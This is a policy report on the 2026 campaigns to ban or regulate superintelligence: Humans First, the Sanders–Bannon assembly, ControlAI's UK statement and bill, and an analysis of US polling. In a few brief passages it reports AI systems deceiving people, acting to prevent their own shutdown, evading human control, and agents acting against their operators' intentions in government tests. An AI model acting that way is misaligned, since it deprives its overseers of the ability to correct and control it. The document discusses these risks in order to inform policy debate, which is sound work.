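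Joe Allen had discussed such ideas with Bannon on *War Room* for five years before leaving to help start Humans First, a campaign group launched in early 2026 as a joint venture of left and right. Spitfire News, an independent newsletter, counted nine of the group's town halls in March and attended one in a New York church. More than fifty people came, and all three speakers had backgrounds in left-wing organising. They asked politicians to pledge to refuse money from 11 AI companies and their major investors. Allen, who sat in the back corner, said afterwards that his support for Trump did not depend on how the president handled AI, and that he saw AI splitting both the MAGA base and the left.

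The joint venture lasted a month after that meeting. Humans First then relaunched as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a co-founder of Women for Trump who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the original plan was a great idea in theory but could not have worked in practice, because left and right used different language and worked in completely different ways.

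Kremer said she joined because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping adults to commit crimes or kill themselves, and she was angry at how much AI companies spent on lobbying. She also argued that the companies behind AI were the ones that had thrown Trump off social media. These reasons had little to do with superintelligence. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release, which is a demand for mandatory standards rather than a ban.

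Some of Trump's other allies suspect that Humans First is a front. The group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety, and the Examiner traces its early funding to Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances. The conservative publisher Jordan Schachtel accused its backers of repackaging a regulatory programme for the right: "you can change the wrapper on a product". NBC News reported in *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, called the group "a censorship power play". Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years and that Humans First was independent by the time she joined.

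The funding history shows that people outside the MAGA movement helped start its best-known AI campaign, but not that the campaign's members are insincere. Allen was attacking transhumanism on Bannon's show long before Humans First existed, and parents have their own reasons to worry about their children's use of chatbots.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

The institute's assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026 publicly tested the coalition. The organisers wanted to persuade Congress to move faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote* (2026). The timing helped them, because a few days earlier Amodei had called for a slowdown, Altman and Musk had backed the call, and Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax.

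The programme was as mixed as the list of signatories. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that two parents spoke about the conversations their children had with chatbots before killing themselves, the actress Ashley Judd discussed AI's bias against women, and the institute's experts covered automated weapons and superintelligence. Clergy from several denominations also took part.

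Sanders, who was about to introduce his bill against superintelligence, said that regulating AI was neither a progressive nor a conservative issue but "as American as apple pie". He welcomed the promises from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down but did not think they were enough, comparing them to easing off the accelerator while driving toward a cliff. He also challenged AI executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want guardrails. Bannon spoke next and said Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk". He accused the companies of wanting the public to bear the risks, including bailouts, while they kept the profits.

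Sanders, a socialist, and Bannon, a Trump ally, gave much the same account of the danger and of who was to blame. Javaid and Huo (2026) call the two men's remedies "far apart" in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*. Sanders wants Congress to legislate, while Bannon prefers executive action. That preference is awkward because Bannon has endorsed a principle against deciding AI's role in society by "unilateral corporate or government decree".

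They disagree even more about China. Bannon wanted to go beyond chips and "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI away from the Chinese Communist Party, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. That would make it hard to get the treaty Sanders wants. A treaty needs Xi Jinping's consent and a way to check that each side complies, and a total technological embargo is unlikely to secure either. Bannon could have defended the embargo as a way to force China to negotiate, but he did not do so in the remarks that reporters quoted.

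Progressives came away somewhat optimistic. Representative Greg Casar told the audience that "we are closer than ever to breaking the dam on serious AI protections". On the same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose the race". The House was due to leave Washington two days later and not return until after the elections. Shepard and Birnbaum thought any AI bill had a slim chance of passing by the end of the year.

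### What so broad a coalition can achieve

Weingarten made the best case for a broad coalition. She told Nguyen that the teachers' federation could press for child safety on its own, but only up to a point. Lawmakers would be more nervous if other unions, churches and some conservatives joined it, and she thought the public would have to force a reluctant government to act. In Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), Tegmark called the declaration the first clear alternative to the AI race to have such broad backing. The institute's own poll, released with the declaration, found that large majorities of voters in both parties supported its principles.

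A broad coalition helps show a politician that a position is safe to hold. It helps less when the politician has to choose between bills, and the institute cannot reward or punish that choice at an election because its charitable status bars it from endorsing candidates. Humans First could not keep its left and right wings in one organisation for more than a few months. The declaration has lasted longer, but its signers have to do much less together.

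Spitfire News raised the harder problem of who would enforce any laws the coalition wins. Humans First supported a Florida bill that would stop children from opening companion chatbot accounts without a parent's consent. Such a law would probably require adults to prove their age too, perhaps by uploading identity documents to a private company, and the officials enforcing it would answer to Governor Ron DeSantis. At the New York town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them. The declaration promises both child protection and data privacy but does not say which takes priority, so progressives and conservatives who sign it can still disagree about a bill that forces a choice between the two.

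## ControlAI's lobbying of members of parliament

ControlAI, one of the AI safety groups that signed the declaration, lobbies politicians one at a time. It is a non-profit whose backers include Jaan Tallinn, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. It wants every country to ban superintelligence, and by May 2026 it had persuaded 125 British politicians to sign a statement about the danger. The statement committed them to much less than a ban, but some have since asked for one. In September, a Labour MP introduced a bill that ControlAI had written. The government acknowledges the risks of advanced AI but has refused to support the bill.

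### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes a two-step strategy. Campaigners first write policies that would stop the development of superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. They then explain the problem to everyone involved in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each of them to take a position. The policies would ban deliberately developing superintelligence, ban precursors such as automated AI research, and create a licensing system for advanced AI. Before running a model, companies would also have to demonstrate that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Aguirre's plan includes licensing and proof of safety too, but he also wants to stop companies from building AGI, which ControlAI does not list as a target.

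In Britain, ControlAI's advisers contact politicians cold, brief them on the risk of extinction and ask them to sign the statement. Later they ask for more, such as a speech, a debate or an amendment. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, an assessment by lgonza and a co-author for the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the fullest figures. ControlAI started in late 2024 with no contacts in parliament, and about three of its staff worked on British politicians. By 5 May 2026 they had held more than 160 meetings. Of the politicians briefed who had not already supported the campaign, about 48.5% signed, up from just over a third in the pilot.

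Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this conflict of interest. Many of their numbers come from ControlAI. The success rate also covers only politicians who agreed to a meeting, and they were presumably more open to the idea than their colleagues. Still, most of the signatures clearly came from the briefings. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures.

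### What the British statement endorses

ControlAI's four-sentence *Campaign Statement* notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It praises "specialised AIs", such as those that advance science and medicine, for boosting growth, innovation and public services, but warns that "superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security". It says the government can get the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise in its 2024 election manifesto.

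The statement's second and third sentences give the basic argument for a tool-only policy, but the fourth is a call only for mandatory standards, which would leave AGI legal. The statement also omits everything between specialised and superintelligent systems, including the general-purpose chatbots and agents that most people now mean by AI.

Luciana Berger, a Labour peer leading the campaign in the Lords, defines success modestly. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, quotes her as wanting serious investment in Britain's own AI, formal recognition of superintelligent AI as a security threat, and guardrails. None of these is a ban, and the investment could easily fund more capable models.

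Presenting superintelligence as a security threat probably helps with politicians who would find talk of extinction embarrassing. It appeals to some people with a defence background. On retiring from the Lords, a former defence secretary wrote for RUSI, a London defence think tank, that superintelligent AI was a threat comparable in scale to nuclear war.

### Who signed

The campaign passed 20 signatures in under three months and reached 90 on 11 November 2025, when ControlAI (2025) announced that the Conservative peer Zac Goldsmith had joined. It had more than 100 by December. Of the 125 signatories in May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* still gave the total as "over 125", so recruitment seems to have slowed.

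ControlAI's published list that May was slightly behind its own count, with 44 MPs, 44 peers and all 32 devolved members. It gives no parties, but the MPs divide as follows by the party each represented at the 2024 election:

| Party | MPs who signed | MPs elected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 411 |
| Scottish National Party | 5 | 9 |
| Green | 4 | 4 |
| Plaid Cymru | 4 | 4 |
| Conservative | 3 | 121 |
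| Liberal Democrat | 1 | 72 |
| SDLP | 1 | 2 |
| Alliance | 1 | 1 |

The campaign is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but its support in the Commons is uneven. Every Green and Plaid Cymru MP supports it, as do about one in sixteen Labour MPs; hardly any MPs from the two largest opposition parties have joined them. Conservative supporters are more common among the peers, and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

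lgonza considers this one of the fastest campaigns of its kind in recent British politics. Zero Hour, which lobbies for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. The comparison treats ControlAI's statement as a demanding thing to sign, which seems generous, since a Labour MP who signs it is asking the government to keep a Labour promise. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" is a better guide to what it takes to change the law. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the campaign began.

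ControlAI has far less access to ministers than to backbenchers. It has briefed the prime minister's office, but between October 2024 and December 2025 ministers recorded at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

### From regulation to a ban

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, called for regulation in December 2025 in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). In March 2026 he tabled an amendment to a cyber security bill, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. Eleven Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs co-sponsored it, including two other signatories, John McDonnell and Desmond Swayne. The Commons had not considered it by May.

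On 8 September Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). Butler, McDonnell, Goldsmith and Arlene Foster had all signed the earlier statement, so at least these four backed binding regulation first and then a ban.

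ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence as any AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not depend on a comparison with human experts. A regulator could not easily test for superintelligence in advance, so the bill also restricts four skills that ControlAI regards as signs that a system is approaching it: hacking, manipulating people into causing harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as weapons. A skill counts only if the AI can use it without meaningful human direction.

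Those restrictions would reach well beyond superintelligence. The bill doesn't mention AGI, but it would forbid many of the ways a company might build it. It would be a crime to give even the imaginary system described earlier, which only matches the best specialists, training designed to make it materially better at hacking or earning money by itself. It would also be a crime to use AI to automate AI research unless a person approved each important stage. Good intentions would be no defence. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater.

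Like Aguirre, ControlAI is most worried about what an AI can do by itself. A program that found security flaws only under a researcher's direction would not have the hacking skill that the bill forbids. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the bill has no condition for lifting the ban, so Parliament would have to repeal it to allow superintelligence, even if scientists agreed that it was safe.

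MLex noted in *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) that backbench bills without government support rarely become law. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for 13 November. It probably did not happen, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate planned for six days later as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru signatory, wanted binding rules for the most powerful systems and restrictions on "runaway machine intelligence". Parliament does not seem to have voted on a ban, so nobody can yet compare the signatures with votes.

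### What ministers replied

When the campaign passed 100 signatures in December 2025, the technology department's answer was that "AI is already regulated in the UK", as California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* reported. Signatories and their allies then raised the subject repeatedly in Parliament:

- On 10 December, the MP Iqbal Mohamed opened a debate on AI safety with help from PauseAI. Anneliese Dodds, a signatory and former minister, told the government that people would not adopt AI without the regulation they were asking for, in a speech that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces.
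- On 8 January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative signatory, called superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" and included a ban among his demands (Parallel Parliament (2026) has the transcript).
- On 29 January, Lord Hunt, a Labour signatory, asked what plans the government had to propose an international moratorium. He thanked ControlAI for its support. The Bishop of Hereford, who also signed the statement, urged ministers to agree.

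Baroness Lloyd, a junior technology minister, turned Hunt down. She agreed that AI must remain "secure and controllable", but said that becoming a global leader in developing and using it was "the way that will keep us safest of all", the Church Times reported. Three days earlier, the government had told peers that people still disagreed about what superintelligence was and whether it was possible, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). The two replies are hard to reconcile, because a country can't be confident that leading the field will protect it if nobody knows whether superintelligence is possible.

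Events in the summer made the earlier replies harder to repeat. Several AI agents acted in ways their operators had not intended, including in tests at the government's AI Security Institute. Burnham, who had become prime minister by late July, gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at cabinet meetings. The day before Sobel introduced his bill, Narayan (2026) told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that people's ability to understand and control these systems had to advance along with the systems' capabilities.

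The government still said that the bill was not the right approach, but *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. Two weeks later, Narayan wrote to a Commons committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration. When Goldsmith asked about international talks on superintelligent AI, Lord Wood described Britain's work with other countries on testing AI in a written answer on 28 September, but did not mention superintelligence.

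Burnham went further in his evidence to senior MPs on 30 November, transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute, which believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. He proposed four principles for the G20: human control at every level, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. Under the first, AI "does what we want" and people can intervene when it goes wrong. Burnham wants countries to agree that humans must always retain control, according to Self (2026) in *Burnham*.

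That closely resembles campaigners' description of tool AI, and Burnham is using the G20 presidency much as the 70 parliamentarians had asked. But companies could satisfy all four principles by meeting mandatory standards, and he did not propose to prohibit anything. He also credited the institute's letter and his talks with AI companies and other leaders. ControlAI may have made it safer for a prime minister to raise the subject, but Burnham's evidence doesn't show that the group changed his mind.

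### Why others declined

About half the politicians ControlAI briefed did not sign, and most of them have not publicly explained why. The objections politicians have made openly are therefore only a rough guide to the reasons for not signing.

Some parliamentarians share the aim but doubt it is achievable. One peer in the January debate, quoted in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president. ControlAI answers that individual countries have to act first and then build pressure for a treaty. This is reasonable up to a point for Britain, because a ban there would constrain Google DeepMind, a leading developer with its headquarters in London, but the bill would not apply to work done wholly abroad.

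Others object to new rules in general. Lord Harper, a Conservative, told peers in June 2026 that existing regulators should apply a few broad principles and weigh them against their duties to promote growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He was arguing against a single AI regulator, not responding to ControlAI, but the same objection would apply to the bill's licensing-style controls. Narayan objected to the tone of the debate and wanted a middle ground between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

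### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI asks for more in Canada than it did in Britain. Signatories of the Canadian version of its *Campaign Statement* say that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. By August 2026 more than 30 Canadian lawmakers supported the campaign. Martin Champoux signed for all the Bloc Québécois MPs. There are a little over 20 of them, so they probably make up most of the supporters. One staff member met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months, and several parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

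The German campaign is much less advanced. The German version of the statement has only one named supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and its text still called for Canada rather than Germany to negotiate the treaty.

In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of slightly more than one full-time employee. It has drafted an American bill too, but its published totals of supporters cover only Britain and Canada.

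## What polls show about controllable AI and superintelligence

In US polls, large majorities say AI should stay under human control, and more than half oppose building superintelligence, at least until someone shows that it is safe. But when a pollster offered likely voters a choice between mandatory standards and a temporary ban on more powerful AI, they chose standards by three to one. None of the questions described below offers a choice between tool AI and AGI, so the evidence about a tool-only policy is indirect.

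### The Future of Life Institute's polls

The Future of Life Institute published a poll on advanced AI on 19 October 2025, three days before the Statement on Superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October. The margin of error was 2.2 percentage points.

Most people have no settled idea of what AGI or superintelligence is, so Bryson Gillette first described two kinds of AI to respondents, in wording reproduced in its *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). "Expert-level AI" pursues complex goals independently and performs as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to what campaigners mean by AGI. "Superhuman AI" significantly exceeds the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks.

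On superhuman AI, 64% thought that developers should either never build it or wait until they had confirmed it could be controlled and made safe, including 30% who said never. On expert-level AI, the total was 57%, with 17% who said never and 40% who would wait for that confirmation.

The second result gets less attention but matters more for a tool-only policy that covers AGI. It suggests that a majority would keep AGI off limits for now, but few want to rule it out forever. Aguirre holds much the same view.

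The summary of the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) is imprecise in reporting that only 5% support "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". That figure covers only people who wanted the technology developed as quickly as possible. Roughly another 11% wanted superhuman AI developed through normal business processes, which is arguably a better description of the status quo. Together, the two groups make up about 16%, still a small minority but about three times the reported 5%.

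Respondents also rated several approaches to AI development separately. Some 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, about as many supported testing AI like medicines, and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. More people supported "regulation like software" than the pause. Given these figures, at least a third of the sample supported regulating AI both like medicines and like software, even though software doesn't need approval before it goes on sale. These people were probably expressing a general wish for rules rather than choosing a policy.

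Among people who scored highest on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under present conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. This seems to help the campaigners a great deal, but the score partly measures worry. The quiz counted it as correct to answer that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and someone who already fears AI is more likely to guess those answers. By contrast, 46% of people who described themselves as advanced or expert users supported unrestricted development.

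The institute's second poll accompanied the Pro-Human AI Declaration. It surveyed 1,004 likely voters online on 19 and 20 February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. The summary doesn't name a polling firm. Voters agreed by 69% to 9% with the declaration's conditional prohibition on superintelligence, which is almost exactly what the Statement on Superintelligence demands. No other poll described here tests that demand as directly.

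The prohibition was also the least popular of the principles whose results the Future of Life Institute reported. The most popular was that operators should be able to shut down powerful systems promptly (83%). Criminal penalties for some executives, labels on AI-generated content, and independent review before highly autonomous systems are developed each got 77%. A campaigner choosing a demand only for its popularity would therefore choose an off-switch, though the gap is small and the prohibition is still very popular.

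In February's headline result, people preferred the first of two visions of the future by 80% to 10%. In the first, AI serves people and doesn't replace them, humans stay in charge, nobody accumulates too much power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong and companies are accountable for harm. In the second, progress is fast, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, heavy rules are avoided and markets determine what works. A parent worried only about chatbots, a privacy campaigner and someone who fears extinction would all choose the first. The result therefore shows that the declaration's general outlook is popular, including among 2024 Trump voters, 73% of whom chose it, but not which of the six or so promises people were choosing.

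### How the alternative changes the answer

A survey by the AI Policy Institute, a US group that polls on AI policy, shows how much people's answers depend on the options a pollster offers. The institute questioned 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a margin of error of 4.2 points. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the exact wording of the questions.

On one item, respondents agreed by 82% to 8% that companies should hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they can control it. Taken alone, this looks like overwhelming support for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence.

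The survey then put three policies against each other in pairs:

- **No regulation.** Makers of AI models would face no new rules, and people who used the models illegally would bear all the responsibility.
- **A ban.** Building AI more powerful than today's would be illegal "for the time being", until further research proved that such systems would be safe.
- **Regulatory guardrails.** Companies would have to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including measures to stop AI from helping to make bioweapons or evading human control.

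Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, and guardrails to no regulation by 78% to 8%. When choosing between guardrails and the ban, 66% chose guardrails and 21% chose the ban. The ban's description was essentially the same in both questions that included it, and its support fell by two thirds because the alternative had changed.

These answers are rational for a voter who ranks standards first, a ban second and doing nothing last. That voter picks the ban over nothing and standards over the ban. Most of the sample seem to have had something like this ranking, so a campaigner could truthfully report that voters prefer a ban by nearly four to one, and an opponent that they reject it by three to one. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition".

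Majorities of both parties preferred the ban to no regulation (73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans). When guardrails were the alternative, support for the ban fell to 26% among Democrats and 18% among Republicans.

In a similar experiment on data centres, 57% preferred to ban a local data centre if there were no AI rules. When the data centre came with guardrails, 38% still wanted the ban and 47% accepted it being built. The ban on data centres therefore kept two thirds of its support when a regulated option was offered, compared with one third for a ban on more powerful AI. People seem to object to data centres themselves, but most seem to object to powerful AI only when it is unregulated.

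However, the 66% to 21% result is about a ban on any AI more powerful than today's, including a passive model that helps doctors and never acts by itself. That ban is a pause by the definitions used earlier, so the result doesn't measure support for a tool-only policy. A tool-only law would allow the passive model, so it might be more popular than the ban.

The other reason is the description of the guardrails as rules that "prevent" AI from evading human control. A voter who took this at face value was choosing between a ban and rules that work, and had little reason to choose the ban. Aguirre's central argument, however, is that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under human control.

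The 82% who wanted proof of control could also have held consistent views. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% of the sample wanted that proof and also preferred guardrails to a ban. These answers are compatible because a mandatory standard can require a company to demonstrate control before it builds anything. They conflict only when a company fails the test or no adequate test exists. In those cases, a strictly enforced standard would stop the project, much as a conditional prohibition would. The survey did not include a question about what should happen then.

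### The autumn 2026 polls

News organisations and universities ran several polls in September 2026, soon after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. These organisations had no campaign to promote, so their results are a good check on the institutes' numbers.

Politico's poll of more than 2,000 adults found the most support for stopping. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 48% agreed AI is now advanced enough that development should pause, including 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 44% of Trump voters. Another 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted to continue building powerful AI for its potential benefits. About two thirds of all respondents saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Only 26% thought AI leaders were giving such warnings as a marketing stunt.

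A CBS News poll, reported on 18 September in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found less support for a halt. Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, even though most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that, given four options for what US companies should do, 30% of adults wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down. It also reports that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% opposed. This is stronger evidence of public support for mandatory standards than most of the institutes' figures, because the question includes a drawback.

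Arranging the results by the alternative on offer shows the same pattern that appeared inside the June survey:

| Poll | What else people could choose | Support for a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, 2025 | Nothing; people rated a pause separately | 64% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No regulation | 63% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Continuing, for the potential benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Slowing down, or two other options | 30% |
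| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory guardrails | 21% |

The pollsters worded the question about stopping AI differently and surveyed different groups, so the exact differences between rows mean little. Only the two AI Policy Institute rows can be compared directly. But the order of the rows is plausible, since support for stopping AI is highest when people have no moderate way to express concern and falls when they can ask for slower development or for rules.

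The fourth independent poll asked about the pace of AI development, not about a stop. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 8% thought development was too slow.

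Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had reported almost the same figure, 63%, from a survey in February. The two results don't show whether views changed over a summer of alarming news, because 16% of Pew's sample said they weren't sure, while hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll gave no opinion.

AP-NORC also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults rated keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, according to the Associated Press story *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), published in Fortune. About half said this of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. The low figure for China is awkward for politicians who say that a slowdown would lose the race, but it doesn't prove that voters would accept losing, because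 they rated each goal separately without having to choose between them. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 71% put keeping AI from America's enemies and preserving the country's strategic advantage ahead of giving developers freedom to innovate.

A later Bryson Gillette survey of 1,000 registered voters, conducted at the end of September 2026, asked about superintelligence without any conditions. It defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58% opposed companies building it and 61% believed that people would keep little or no control over it.

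The 58% figure may be more useful to campaigners than the 69% or 82%, even though it is lower. Opposing the building of superintelligence is a stronger position than agreeing that companies should wait until they can show control, because someone who agrees with that may be quite optimistic that they will. But voters can oppose building superintelligence without wanting to make it a crime.

In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of adults were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. This result should be less welcome to tool-AI campaigners, because a tool-only policy is aimed mainly at the second danger. Criminals and governments could still misuse the AI it permits, since a perfectly obedient tool would do whatever they told it to.

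### Testing the evidence

The most obvious weakness in the campaigners' polls is that they use statements few people would want to reject. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement, particularly when they haven't thought about the subject and haven't heard a reason to disagree. In the June survey, 86% agreed that "There should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems." Another item, which got 84% support, asserted that there is "a serious risk of losing control" before asking whether Congress should ensure that this risk is addressed. A person who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to watch for it had no accurate answer to give.

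Other questions in that survey summarised the arguments for and against a proposal. Support for these proposals ranged from 55% for agreeing shared international safety standards to 71% for compulsory safety tests before release. The lower numbers could be due to the arguments or to differences between the proposals, but they are what one would expect if some of the agreement is shallow.

The AI Policy Institute says it used neutral ordering and balanced framing, avoided leading questions, and published every question in full. It also asked about federal oversight in eight different ways and found majorities of 59% to 78% in favour each time. That is a good defence of the claim that voters want oversight, but none of the eight questions was about a ban.

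The institute also says that its main questions presented regulation along with the counterargument, but the published wording of the three most important ones doesn't include it. Those questions, which offered choices among guardrails, a ban and no regulation, describe each policy without mentioning slower medical progress, lost jobs in the industry or China, so voters who preferred the ban to no regulation weren't asked to consider its possible drawbacks.

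A poll can also produce a lopsided result because few people would defend the losing option. Only 8% chose "no regulation" of AI when the alternative was guardrails. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (August 2026) included a reason for the less restrictive option, and 25% favoured minimal regulation "to promote innovation", while 59% wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks. The cautious side led by 34 points, compared with 70 when the other option was no regulation. The Future of Life Institute's 80% to 10% result might also narrow if the second vision promised faster cures.

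Fuller arguments do not always reduce support, however. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) reports a summer 2025 survey in which the Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults a briefing and the strongest arguments for and against each of several proposals. Experts from each side had checked the material. After reading it, 79% still wanted AI that makes decisions in areas such as healthcare and banking to pass a government test before anyone could use it, and 74% wanted the United States to work towards a treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously.

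That second result deserves more attention from campaigners than it seems to get. A ban on one kind of autonomous AI kept large majorities in both parties after people had read the case against the ban. This doesn't show that people would also ban an autonomous research assistant, because a machine that decides whom to shoot is much easier to object to. But a pollster could test support for a ban on superintelligence in the same way, and the result would be more informative than another agree-or-disagree question.

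Reading out descriptions beforehand creates a different problem, because they can influence the answers. Bryson Gillette had to explain expert-level and superhuman AI, and it presented both as controversial, with benefits as well as risks. It also asked about benefits such as ending disease, which 58% considered a good reason to develop superhuman AI. This was fairer than describing only the dangers. But the description of superhuman AI also said that many researchers expect expert-level AI to lead to it rapidly, perhaps within weeks. That is one of the campaigners' main arguments, and the poll didn't explain why other researchers doubt it. Respondents therefore knew more about the debate than most voters do, and the 64% is best understood as what people think after a short and slightly worrying introduction.

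### Who answers, and who pays

The AI Policy Institute buys its samples from panels that anyone can join, usually for a small reward. AP-NORC and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania use panels recruited by random selection. Weighting can give an opt-in sample the right proportions of men, graduates and Trump voters, but people who sign up for online surveys may still think about technology differently from people who don't.

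The two kinds of panel produced different results by age. The AI Policy Institute found that 41% of voters under 35 and 73% of those aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, and called this the widest demographic split in its study. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with 47% of adults under 30 and 30% of those aged 65 and over expecting in June and July 2026 that AI would have a negative effect on the country over ten years. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 or older.

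The questions were different, and likely voters aren't the same population as all adults. A complete reversal still suggests a problem with one set of samples, more likely the opt-in panel, which may attract young people who are unusually fond of technology. The other two polls are worth checking before a campaigner targets pensioners because of the AI Policy Institute's figures.

The national totals look more reliable. The AI Policy Institute reports that YouGov, an established polling company, repeated some of its questions in 2023 with identical wording and got similar answers. Both panels rely on people who sign up, however, so the comparison might miss a bias they share. Annenberg's randomly recruited panel provides better evidence. In that panel, 68% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% thought it had done too much. The AI Policy Institute and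 the Future of Life Institute also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, which in the February poll included questions about politicians and policies that don't exist. These checks catch people who click without reading, but they don't correct the bias from one-sided questions.

Each sponsor's headline result supports its own programme. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a ban on superintelligence, found large majorities for prohibition, and its poll on the declaration tested the declaration's own principles. The AI Policy Institute found more support for standards than for prohibition. It describes its work as independent, but its *New Polling* (2026) quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that lobbies on AI, referring to "our polling" and concluding that "we need AI legislation now".

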